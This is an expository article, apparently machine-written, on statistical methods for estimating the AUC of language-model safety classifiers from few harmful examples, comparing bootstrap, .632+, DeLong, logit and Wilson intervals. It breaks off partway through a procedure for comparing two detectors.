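# Estimating the AUC of a safety classifier from few harmful prompts: the .632+ bootstrap and its alternatives

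## Safety classifiers, AUC and what is to be estimated

A safety classifier is a program that scores the harmfulness of prompts sent to a language model or of the text the model returns. Developers use these scores to block requests, stop a response partway, or pass a conversation to a more expensive check. They often judge a classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one.

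The .632+ bootstrap estimates how well a classifier will do on new data when the only labelled data are those used to build it. Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani introduced it in 1997 for error rates, and statisticians later extended it to AUC. It interests safety teams because harmful examples can be so few that a team wants to use them all to build the classifier, which leaves none for testing. Whether it is suitable depends on how the team built the classifier and which AUC they want to estimate.

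From here on, a detector is a safety classifier that scores each item, a positive is an item labelled harmful, and a negative is an item labelled harmless.

### Three kinds of detector

A guard model is a language model trained further on labelled examples to work as a dedicated classifier. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which appeared in 2023 and classifies prompts and responses against a list of risks. The paper compares its own model, also called GLiGuard, with six others, including Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. Those six have 7 to 27 billion parameters and write their verdict as text. The GLiGuard model has 0.3 billion and instead computes a probability for each label in a single pass. Such a probability can serve directly as a harmfulness score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*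 (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) got a score from ordinary language models by replacing the layer that picks the next word with a small classifying layer and training the whole model on examples.

A language model can also act as a judge, given a written instruction and no extra training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on catching requests for help with cyberattacks, defines this kind of detector as a prompt paired with a language model, so changing the prompt's wording makes a new detector. The system appends the text in question to the prompt and reads the model's answer. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) likewise defines a separate classifier for each system prompt, with an output of either 0 or 1. McKenzie and colleagues instead produced a probability. They gave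 the model two possible continuations, one calling the text high-stakes (likely to lead to significant harm) and one calling it low-stakes, and converted the relative likelihood of the two into a probability.

A linear probe computes a score from the activations of a language model that is already running. Activations are the long list of numbers that the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in its final layer, at the last token of the user's message, and finds the weights by logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a set of numbers. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe takes almost no extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes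 performed about as well as prompted or fine-tuned medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

A probe that is much smaller than a guard model can still have far more weights than many teams have harmful examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) gives the size of a last-token probe on a 7-billion-parameter model as 3,584 weights. With 20 positives, that is about 0.006 events per variable, the ratio of positives (strictly, items of the rarer class) to fitted coefficients.

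### Why positives are scarce

Models rarely produce harmful outputs. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines about 42,000 responses from seven models to single prompts. Even when the prompt was labeled malicious, at least 93% of the responses were safe. At that rate, getting 100 harmful responses requires collecting and labeling more than 1,400 responses to malicious prompts.

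Harmful prompts are easier to obtain, but in some fields only a specialist can label them. Kramár and colleagues used short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had curated and labelled. Their training data contained 1,928 of these prompts but only 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several exchanges.

Cases of a model deliberately misbehaving are even scarcer. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) study what happens when a developer has between one and ten such cases and thousands of ordinary ones. For their main results, they set no positives aside for choosing settings, reasoning that a developer with so few could not spare any.

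Wu and Wei point out that each new model and each new area of harm needs a retrained probe and new labels.

One way to get more positives is to generate them. Wu and Wei built six datasets of up to a million labelled items each, partly by having Claude rewrite known harmful requests and write a harmless counterpart to each. Generating examples helps much less when there are only a few real cases to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write new examples from one to ten real ones. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but tenfold and twentyfold expansion made the probes worse, apparently because they had begun to fit the generator's style. A thousand rewrites of ten requests carry little more statistical information than the ten requests themselves.

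Public test sets vary widely in the number of items in each class. Most of the counts below come from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The sets are still in use. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) evaluates on ToxicChat and Aegis with the same counts, and Zaratiana and colleagues use OpenAI Moderation, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests. The WildJailbreak figures are from *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity language model. The MTS Dialog figures are from McKenzie and colleagues, who count high-stakes conversations as positives.

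| Test set | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 | 1,158 |
| ToxicChat (real messages to a chatbot) | 362 | 2,491 |
| Aegis, prompts only | 233 | 126 |
| WildJailbreak, evaluation split | 2,000 | 210 |
| MTS Dialog (medical conversations) | 43 | 43 |
| HarmBench, prompts only | 239 | 0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 0 |

HarmBench prompts and SimpleSafetyTests contain no harmless prompts (negatives), so neither is enough on its own to compute an AUC. Adding negatives from another dataset makes the calculation possible, but the classifier may then score well by telling the two datasets apart. Companies have larger datasets, but these are also imbalanced. For example, the test data of Kramár and colleagues include 33,132 short harmless prompts, 918 short attacks and 320 multi-turn attacks.

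### The ROC curve and AUC

A score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. The true-positive rate is the share of positives above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives above it. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, and the AUC is the area under that curve.

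A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks harmless examples above harmful ones more often than not. *AERIC* (2026) presents a small monitor that reads a model's activations while the model writes a response. On a test set of harmful advice, the paper reports an AUC of 0.86 for this monitor and 0.37 for ShieldGemma.

Yousef (2019), in *AUC*, sets out why the area equals the probability in the definition, and gives the formula for estimating it from data. Let $s_1,\dots,s_m$ be the scores of the $m$ positives and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the scores of the $n$ negatives. Then

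$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\psi(s_i,t_j),\qquad \psi(s,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s>t\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } s=t\\ 0 & \text{if } s<t\end{cases}$$

The empirical AUC is the Mann-Whitney statistic, divided by the number of positive-negative pairs. It equals the fraction of those pairs in which the positive scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

Take three positives with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives with scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. There are twelve comparisons:

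| | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The AUC is 9.5 / 12, or 0.79. Drawing the ROC curve for these seven items and measuring the area under it with trapezoids gives the same number.

Ties matter a lot for judges that only answer yes or no. With two possible scores, the formula reduces to the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). *CT0* shows how this can mislead. Its slow judge caught 1,931 of the 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests and wrongly flagged 30 of the 210 harmless ones, for an AUC of 0.91. The system's fast scorer, which gives graded scores, has an AUC of 0.966. Yet at a comparable setting the fast scorer catches slightly fewer harmful requests (95.5%) and wrongly flags more harmless ones (16.2% against 14.3%).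 The judge is the better detector at its only threshold, but its AUC is lower because a yes-or-no answer cannot rank two items that get the same answer.

AUC does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. A test set with equal numbers of each and one with a hundred negatives per positive estimate the same AUC, provided that both sets draw their positives from the same distribution and their negatives from the same distribution. The ratio does affect the precision of the estimate.

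### 20,000 pairs, 20 harmful items

An error rate is an average over single items, each classified correctly or incorrectly, whereas AUC is an average over pairs made up of one item from each class. Yousef therefore calls AUC a two-sample statistic.

With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, the formula makes 20,000 comparisons, but these provide less evidence than 20,000 independent comparisons would, because each positive is used 1,000 times. If one positive is unusually easy to spot, it outscores the negative in nearly all of its comparisons. The AUC is also the average, over the positives, of the share of negatives each one outscores, with ties counting half. In the worked example the shares are 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and their mean is 0.79. With 20 positives the AUC is an average of 20 numbers, however many negatives there are. Moving one positive from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers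 the AUC by 0.05, while moving one negative from the bottom to the top lowers it by 0.001.

Treating the 20,000 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of about 0.003 at an AUC of 0.8, but a single harmful prompt can move the estimate by more than fifteen times that. Collecting another 100,000 negatives would let us estimate each of the 20 shares very precisely, but there would still be only 20 of them.

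So the first number to check is the size of the rarer class, which is not always the harmful one. In WildJailbreak, the 210 harmless requests limit the precision of the AUC estimate.

### The bootstrap, and how to judge an estimate

An AUC computed from a sample depends partly on which items happened to be sampled. The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much the AUC would vary between samples by treating the original sample as the whole population and drawing new samples from it. Each bootstrap sample is the same size as the original and is drawn with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others are left out.

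For AUC it makes sense to draw positives and negatives separately, which is called a stratified bootstrap. An unstratified draw from 20 positives and 1,000 negatives would usually contain between 11 and 29 positives. If the team fixed both counts in advance, this adds variation unrelated to the detector. In the worked example, one stratified draw might give positives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 and negatives 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, for an AUC of 10 / 12, or 0.83. After a couple of thousand draws, the standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error of the original 0.79, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is the simplest 95% interval. With three positives it would be a bad interval, and more draws would not fix it because they add no new harmful prompts. Yousef puts the usual number of draws at up to 200 for a standard error, and at up to thousands when the statistic is a classifier's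 performance.

Four terms describe how good an estimation method is, and all of them refer to how the method would perform if someone repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh data.

Bias is the average error: a method that gives 0.90 on average when the truth is 0.85 has a bias of 0.05. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and its square root is the standard deviation. Root mean squared error combines the two,

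$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}},$$

and is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. A method with a bias of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an RMSE of 0.054. An unbiased method with a standard deviation of 0.07 does worse. This is why a method that is knowingly a little biased can still be the sensible choice with few positives.

The coverage of an interval is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. If its coverage is 85%, it misses the true value three times as often as it should. Researchers can't measure coverage from a single dataset, so they estimate it by simulation, where they set the true value themselves.

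### Did the test items help to build the detector?

A detector is fixed if all its settings were chosen before anyone looked at the test items. These settings include the weights, the wording of a judge's prompt and the layer a probe reads. A guard model downloaded and run on a new test set is fixed. So is the probe of McKenzie and colleagues, who chose its design because it did best on their development data and kept it even though another design did slightly better on the test sets.

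For a fixed detector, the AUC estimate varies only with the sample of test items, so only those items need resampling. The detector scores each item once, and every bootstrap draw reuses those scores. *AERIC* uses this method. On 1,094 test rows from a dialogue-safety set, its monitor has an AUC of 0.714, with a 95% interval from 0.684 to 0.743. On the 550 rows of harmful advice, the AUC is 0.858, with an interval from 0.822 to 0.893. *AERIC* states that these intervals hold the trained monitor fixed and exclude variation from retraining. Variance formulas can also estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of test items, without resampling.

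Now suppose a team has 20 positives and 1,000 negatives and fits a linear probe with 3,584 weights to all of them. Because the probe has more weights than there are items, it can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled at random. Its apparent AUC, measured on the items it was fitted to, is then 1.0. With shuffled labels, its AUC on new items would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The difference between the apparent AUC and the AUC on new items is the optimism, which is 0.5 in this extreme case. Most people penalize large weights, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

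Resampling the test items does not help here, because the probe already ranks them perfectly. Every bootstrap draw gives an AUC of 1.0, so the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0.

The detector has to be built again in every draw:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample.
2. Run the entire building procedure on it from scratch, including any search over layers, prompts or penalties.
3. Compute the AUC on the items that the sample left out, about 37% of the data on average.
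4. Repeat many times and average.

The result is the out-of-bag AUC. It is free of the optimism just described, because each refitted detector is scored only on items it was not trained on. However, it tends to be too low, because each refitted detector is trained on only about 63.2% of the distinct items and is usually somewhat worse than the one trained on all of them. The .632+ estimate is a weighted average of the apparent AUC and the out-of-bag AUC, with a weight that depends on how badly the detector overfits.

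Refitting a probe on stored activations takes so little compute that a team can do it hundreds of times. Few teams will pay to fine-tune a guard model with billions of parameters that many times, so in practice these methods are useful mostly for probes and other small classifiers.

Yousef contrasts a single dataset that must serve for both training and testing with a sequestered test set, which is held back for one final use and which regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration may demand. A sequestered set removes the problem of optimism, because the trained detector can be treated as fixed when it is tested. But a team with 20 positives that holds back 10 trains a worse detector on the other 10, then tests it on a set where each harmful item carries a weight of 0.1 in the AUC.

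### Which AUC?

*Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) defines two meanings of "AUC on new items" for a detector fitted to the data in hand. Here $\Psi(P,Q)$ is the AUC, measured on data $Q$, of the detector that a building procedure produces from data $P$. The team's sample of $n$ items is $P_n$, and the population it came from is $P_0$.

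The final-detector AUC is $\Psi(P_n,P_0)$, the performance on new items of the one detector the team actually built.

The average-procedure AUC is $\mathbb{E}\{\Psi(P_n^{\dagger},P_0)\}$, where $P_n^{\dagger}$ is another sample of the same size from the same population. It is the mean AUC of the detectors the same procedure would produce from different samples.

Suppose five teams each collect their own 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, follow the same recipe, and end up with probes whose true AUCs are 0.86, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.91. If those five are typical, the average-procedure AUC is 0.87 for every team. The final-detector AUC is the AUC of the probe a team's users actually get, which for the fourth team is 0.79.

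Anyone about to deploy or approve a particular detector wants the final-detector AUC. The average-procedure AUC is for people deciding which probe design to use or how many more labels to buy. *Predictive Performance Test based on the Exhaustive Nested Cross-Validation for High-dimensional data* (2024) describes the same average, for prediction error, as a way to evaluate a fitting method independently of any particular sample. The average-procedure AUC also depends on the sample size, so a reported value means little without the number of labels. For example, Wu and Wei fitted a curve for a larger, all-layer probe that judges whether statements are true. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the curve implies an AUC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with a million.

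Resampling gives one number, and people read it as whichever of the two quantities they had in mind. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to this dataset from the average error over possible training sets. Cross-validation tests on each part of the data in turn after training on the rest. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), it estimates the average performance over random training sets, and not necessarily the performance of the predictor in hand. The bootstrap has the same limitation. In Yousef's experiments, bootstrap estimates correlated only weakly with the true AUC of the detector trained on the same data, so the fourth team would probably not learn from its .632+ estimate that it had been unlucky.

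The final-detector AUC is still a usable target, but the interval has to be built for it. Takano and colleagues show that, in large samples, a corrected estimate misses the final-detector AUC mainly because of chance variation in the evaluation items, since the estimate and the target involve the same fitted detector. When the target is the average-procedure AUC, chance variation in the training sample adds to the error or partly cancels it. The same point estimate therefore needs a different interval depending on its target, and readers cannot check an interval reported without one.

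Neither quantity extends beyond the population that the data came from. Within that limit, the choice of method comes down to two things, whether the detector was fixed beforehand and which AUC the reader needs:

| Situation | Quantity | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fixed before anyone saw the test items | AUC of that detector | Resample the test items only, or use a variance formula |
| Detector fitted or tuned on the same items, and about to go into use | Final-detector AUC | Refit in every resample and correct the apparent AUC (.632+ or a rival), with an interval built for this target |
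| Detector fitted or tuned on the same items, to compare recipes or plan labelling | Average-procedure AUC at a stated sample size | Refit in every resample or cross-validate, with an interval that also reflects the luck of the training sample |

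## An uncertainty interval for a detector fixed before the test

When the detector is fixed, its measured AUC varies only with which items are in the test set. Two variance formulas and the bootstrap estimate this variation. For a moderately accurate detector tested on a few hundred positives, they give similar answers, and any of them will do. With 20 positives and an AUC near 1, they can be badly wrong, usually by understating the uncertainty.

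### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a standard error that they could calculate by hand:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUC, $m$ the number of positives and $n$ the number of negatives. $Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both outscore one randomly chosen negative. $Q_2$ is the probability that one randomly chosen positive outscores two randomly chosen negatives. Both can be counted from the scores. For planning, when there are no scores yet, Hanley and McNeil offer a shortcut that needs only the expected AUC:

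$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

The shortcut is exact if the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution.

Take an AUC of 0.95. Then $A^2=0.9025$, $Q_1=0.9048$ and $Q_2=0.9256$, so $Q_1-A^2$ is 0.0023 and $Q_2-A^2$ is 0.0231. With 20 positives and 100 negatives, the numerator is 0.0475 + 19 × 0.0023 + 99 × 0.0231, or about 2.38. Dividing by 2,000 pairs and taking the square root gives 0.0345. Other test sets at the same AUC come out as follows:

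| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.0345 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.0341 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0.0340 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0153 |
| 237 | 1,000 | 0.0100 |

Nine hundred extra negatives bought almost nothing, while 80 extra positives cut the standard error by more than half. The reason is easier to see after dividing the formula through by $mn$. Apart from a small remainder,

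$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{Q_2-A^2}{m}+\frac{Q_1-A^2}{n}=\frac{0.0231}{m}+\frac{0.0023}{n}$$

The first term does not contain $n$, so with 20 positives it is 0.00116 however many negatives the team collects. The standard error therefore cannot fall below the square root of that term, 0.034.

The same expression gives the number of positives needed for a chosen precision. For a standard error of 0.01, the right-hand side must equal 0.0001. This requires about 230 positives (0.0231 / 0.0001) with unlimited negatives, or 237 with 1,000 negatives.

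The figure of 230 positives is on the cautious side, because the exponential model assumes that the scores of positives are much more spread out than those of negatives. Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution made little difference to the standard error. That is about right for classes of equal size, where at an AUC of 0.95 the exponential model gives a standard error roughly 14% larger than two bell curves of equal width would. The choice matters more with 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the positives. The bell curves then give a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.034, and about 110 positives are enough to bring it down to 0.01. Which model is closer depends on the harmful prompts. A set of blatant requests with a few well-disguised ones will have widely spread scores, so 230 is the safer number to plan with.

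A team may care more about the lower end of its interval than about the standard error. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) gives a formula for choosing the sample size based on that lower limit. If the true AUC is 0.9, the formula gives 206 positives and 206 negatives for an 80% chance that the lower limit will be above 0.85. The lower limit was above 0.85 in 83% of 10,000 simulated studies of that size.

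### The DeLong formula

Once the scores exist, there is no need to assume a distribution. The method that DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 starts from the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and from the share of positives that outscore each negative:

$$V_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\psi(s_i,t_j),\qquad W_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\psi(s_i,t_j)$$

As before, $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the scores of the positives and negatives, and $\psi$ marks each comparison 1, ½ or 0. Both sets of shares average to the estimated AUC, $\hat A$. The variance of the AUC is the variance of the first set divided by $m$, plus the variance of the second set divided by $n$:

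$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat A)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(V_i-\hat A)^2+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(W_j-\hat A)^2$$

In the seven-item example of the previous section, the three positives have shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.625, and the four negatives have shares of 0.33, 0.83, 1 and 1. The first sum contributes 0.012 and the second 0.025, so the standard error is the square root of 0.037, or 0.19. We can learn very little from an AUC of 0.79 with a standard error this large, which is expected with only three positives.

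According to Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens-Fisher Problem with Compatible Confidence Intervals*, the DeLong variance estimate is on average slightly too large. For a good detector, the resulting intervals are still often too narrow, because the variance estimate is unstable. Suppose one harmful prompt in twenty is of a kind that the detector misses. A test set that happens to contain none of these gives a high AUC and a small standard error, and therefore a narrow interval around an estimate that is too high.

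### The stratified bootstrap

The stratified bootstrap needs no variance formula, and for a fixed detector it costs almost nothing:

1. Score all the test items and keep two lists, the $m$ scores of the positives and the $n$ scores of the negatives.
2. Draw $m$ scores with replacement from the first list and $n$ scores with replacement from the second.
3. Compute the AUC of the drawn scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
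5. Take the standard deviation of the 2,000 AUCs as the standard error. For an interval, sort them and apply one of the rules below.

Published evaluations often skip the separation in step 2 and draw from the pooled items. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, resamples this way and discards any draw that contains only one class. This is harmless when the test set has plenty of both classes. In a set with three positives and 1,000 negatives, however, about 5% of pooled draws would contain no positives, while stratified draws always contain both classes.

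Very small samples also limit how many distinct bootstrap samples can be drawn. Tasche (2009) counts them in *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves*, which deals with credit scores when few borrowers have defaulted. Six items allow only 462, so a thousand draws must contain repeats, and seven items allow 1,716.

### From a standard error to an interval

The simplest interval is the Wald interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For an AUC of 0.95 from 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, it runs from 0.883 to 1.017, which is above the maximum possible AUC of 1. Cutting the interval off at 1 doesn't correct the lower limit, which is also wrong. Estimates of a high AUC have a long tail towards 0.5 and little room above, so the interval should not extend equally far on both sides.

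Hanley and McNeil give a rule of thumb for when this matters. They convert the standard error into the number of independent pairs, with each item used only once, that would give the same precision. Here the 20,000 comparisons give the same precision as 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0341², or 41, independent pairs. At an AUC of 0.95, we would expect about two of those 41 to be in the wrong order. They advise against the symmetric interval when this expected number is below five. With 100 positives it is about ten, and the Wald interval becomes tolerable.

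The logit interval is computed on the log-odds scale, $\ln\{A/(1-A)\}$, which has no upper limit. The standard error on that scale is the ordinary one divided by $A(1-A)$. In the example, the log-odds are 2.94 with a standard error of 0.034 / 0.0475 = 0.72. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.99. Its lower limit is 0.06 below that of the Wald interval, which is a large difference for a team deciding whether a filter is good enough.

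The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the bootstrap AUCs (from the 50th to the 1,950th of 2,000), so it can't extend past 1. The basic bootstrap interval reflects those two limits around the estimate and can therefore exceed 1.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval also reads its limits off the sorted bootstrap AUCs, but at adjusted positions. For the lower limit, the position is

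$$\alpha_{\text{low}}=\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0-1.96}{1-a(z_0-1.96)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The upper limit uses +1.96 instead. The bias term $z_0$ depends on the share of bootstrap AUCs below the original estimate, and it is 0 if that share is one half. The acceleration $a$ measures skewness, which the method estimates by leaving out one item at a time. If both are zero, the BCa interval is the percentile interval.

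The Wilson interval was designed for simple proportions, such as the share of coin flips that land heads. With $z=1.96$ and the number of positives as its sample size, it is

$$\frac{\hat A+\frac{z^2}{2m}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{m}+\frac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{m}}$$

This treats the AUC as a proportion of $m$ independent successes. That is the worst case when negatives are plentiful, because the shares $V_i$ lie between 0 and 1 and have mean $A$, so their variance is at most $A(1-A)$.

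An awkward but realistic test set shows how much these rules can differ. Nineteen of the 20 positives score above all 1,000 negatives. The last positive, perhaps a request in a cipher that the detector cannot read, scores below every negative. The AUC is 0.95, and the DeLong standard error is 0.05.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.90 | 1.05 |
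| Percentile bootstrap | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Wilson, sample size 20 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Logit | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The basic bootstrap does worst, since reflecting a long lower tail turns it into a long upper one. BCa gets the lower limit about right, but in this example it reads that limit at roughly the second-lowest of 2,000 draws. A different random seed could change it noticeably, so anyone using BCa on a set like this should take 10,000 draws or more. (The BCa figures count ties as half in the bias term. Software that handles ties differently can give a much lower limit.)

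### Coverage in simulations

Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) ran the most useful simulation for high AUCs in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*. They drew normally distributed scores with a true AUC of about 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 and a total sample of 40, 100 or 200, half of it positives, and repeated each combination 10,000 times. The ordinary symmetric interval reached 95% coverage only in the easiest case, with 200 items and an AUC of 0.7. With 40 items and an AUC of 0.9, it covered the true value 89% of the time, so it missed more than twice as often as the intended 5%. The logit interval's coverage stayed between 95% and 96% in every combination.

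Kottas and colleagues also tried unequal classes. Some of the formulas they tested, including the modified Wald interval they propose, use only the AUC and the total number of items. Median coverage of the modified Wald interval fell to 76% when one class had nine times as many items as the other, because the total greatly overstates the information in the data. The logit interval, whose variance is estimated from the scores, fell only slightly below 95%. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* also supports combining the DeLong variance with the logit scale, which gave coverage close to 95% with as few as 63 items in total.

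Tasche's simulation looks more like a safety test set, with 5 to 50 positives and 250 negatives. It compares a symmetric interval with the basic bootstrap. With 15 or fewer positives, both intervals covered the true AUC too rarely, and the bootstrap was clearly worse. With about 20 or more, the difference was negligible. This evidence is limited, however. The true AUC was only 0.72, where the upper limit of 1 causes little trouble, and each setting had only 100 repetitions, so an observed coverage of 95% could easily be off by four points.

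The best evidence here on the percentile and BCa intervals is about proportions. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated samples of 10 to 250 items with true proportions up to 0.95 and took 2,000 bootstrap draws from each. When the true proportion was 0.95, the percentile interval's coverage rarely reached 95% and dropped sharply at some sample sizes. BCa raised the coverage, but problems remained when the sample was small and the proportion high. These results carry over to AUC to the extent that each positive scores either above every negative or below every negative, as in the table above, where the AUC is the proportion 19/20.

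So the logit interval with the DeLong variance is a sensible default. The bootstrap has no clear advantage for the AUC of a fixed detector, though it's useful for quantities that have no variance formula. But the default can fail with 20 positives, 1,000 negatives and a true AUC of 0.95 or more. Many safety teams will face these conditions, which neither Kottas and colleagues nor Tasche tested.

### When the observed AUC is exactly 1

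Perfect separation is not rare in small test sets. *A Wild Bootstrap approach for the selection of biomarkers* reports a medical test that separated 26 patients from 41 controls without error.

Of the methods described so far, only the Wilson interval still works when the detector ranks the test sample perfectly ($A=1$). The others estimate uncertainty from the errors in the sample, and there are none. Every bootstrap draw keeps the perfect ranking, as with the overfitted probe earlier, so the percentile interval runs from 1 to 1. The DeLong shares are all 1, so their variance is zero, and the Hanley-McNeil formula also gives zero. The logit interval fails because the log-odds of 1 are infinite, and BCa fails because no bootstrap AUC lies below the estimate.

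A simple argument gives a lower limit that is still valid. Suppose that there are $m$ positives and at least as many negatives. Pair each positive with a different negative, without looking at the scores. This makes $m$ independent comparisons, and each one comes out right with probability $A$, the true AUC. The chance that all $m$ come out right is $A^m$. Perfect separation requires all of these comparisons to be right and all the others too, so its probability is at most $A^m$. Any AUC for which $A^m$ is below 2.5% is then hard to reconcile with the data, and the lower limit of a 95% interval is

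$$A_{\text{low}}=0.025^{1/m}$$

| Positives, all above every negative | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 368 | 0.99 |

If there are fewer negatives than positives, $m$ is the number of negatives. For a one-sided 5% lower limit, 0.05 replaces 0.025, which gives 0.86 for 20 positives. Even though all 20,000 comparisons came out right, the limit cannot be improved without assumptions about the scores, because a detector that places a fraction $A$ of all positives above every negative and the rest below has a probability of perfect separation of exactly $A^m$.

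Two other methods give similar lower limits for 20 positives. The Wilson lower limit is $m/(m+3.84)$, or 0.84. Anglin proposes adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before bootstrapping, which restored coverage to 95% or more in the simulations of proportions. For AUC, this would mean adding one positive that outscores every negative and one that outscores none, and the percentile interval would then start at 0.86. Anglin tested the method only on proportions and F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall), so its coverage for AUC is unknown.

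Other repairs produce an interval, but not an informative one. The biomarker paper replaced the largest control value with the smallest patient value, which creates one tie and brings the AUC just below 1, so that a logit interval exists. It describes the change as conservative. With 20 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same change gives a lower limit of 0.9996. Kottas and colleagues list a Wald interval with a continuity correction that also works at an AUC of 1. Its lower limit is 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the total sample size, or 0.9995 for these 1,020 items. Both lower limits are too high, because a detector that misses one harmful prompt in twenty has a 36% chance of missing none in a sample of 20.

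The tie shows that the interval can mislead even when the AUC is slightly below 1. A detector that gets one pair in 20,000 wrong has a DeLong variance close to zero, and its logit interval is nearly as misleading as the interval from 1 to 1. When the AUC is at or near 1, the Wilson interval with the number of positives as its sample size is safer.

The difference can be calculated exactly for one population. Suppose 5% of harmful prompts score below every harmless one and the rest score above every harmless one, so the true AUC is 0.95, and the test set has 20 harmful prompts. In 36% of such test sets the observed AUC is 1 and the percentile and Wald intervals miss the true value, so their coverage is 64%. The Wilson interval covers the true value 92% of the time, but it is wider than necessary for detectors with milder errors. Schüürhuis and colleagues offer a compromise, a Wilson-type interval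 that accounts for how far the estimated variance is below its theoretical maximum. In their simulations, it kept satisfactory coverage over a wider range of true AUCs than the standard symmetric interval did.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

Teams usually want to know whether a new detector beats the old one. If both have scored the same test items, their AUCs tend to rise and fall together, since a test set with unusually easy harmful prompts flatters both. The variance of the difference is

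$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_1-\hat A_2)=\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two estimates over repeated test sets. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) introduced this correction in radiology, where two scanning methods often examine the same patients. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.034, the difference has a standard error of 0.048 when the test sets are separate. At a correlation of 0.7 it is 0.026.

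The bootstrap takes account of the correlation automatically, provided that both detectors are evaluated on the same draw:

1. Draw $m$ positives and $n$ negatives with replacement, keeping each item's two scores together.
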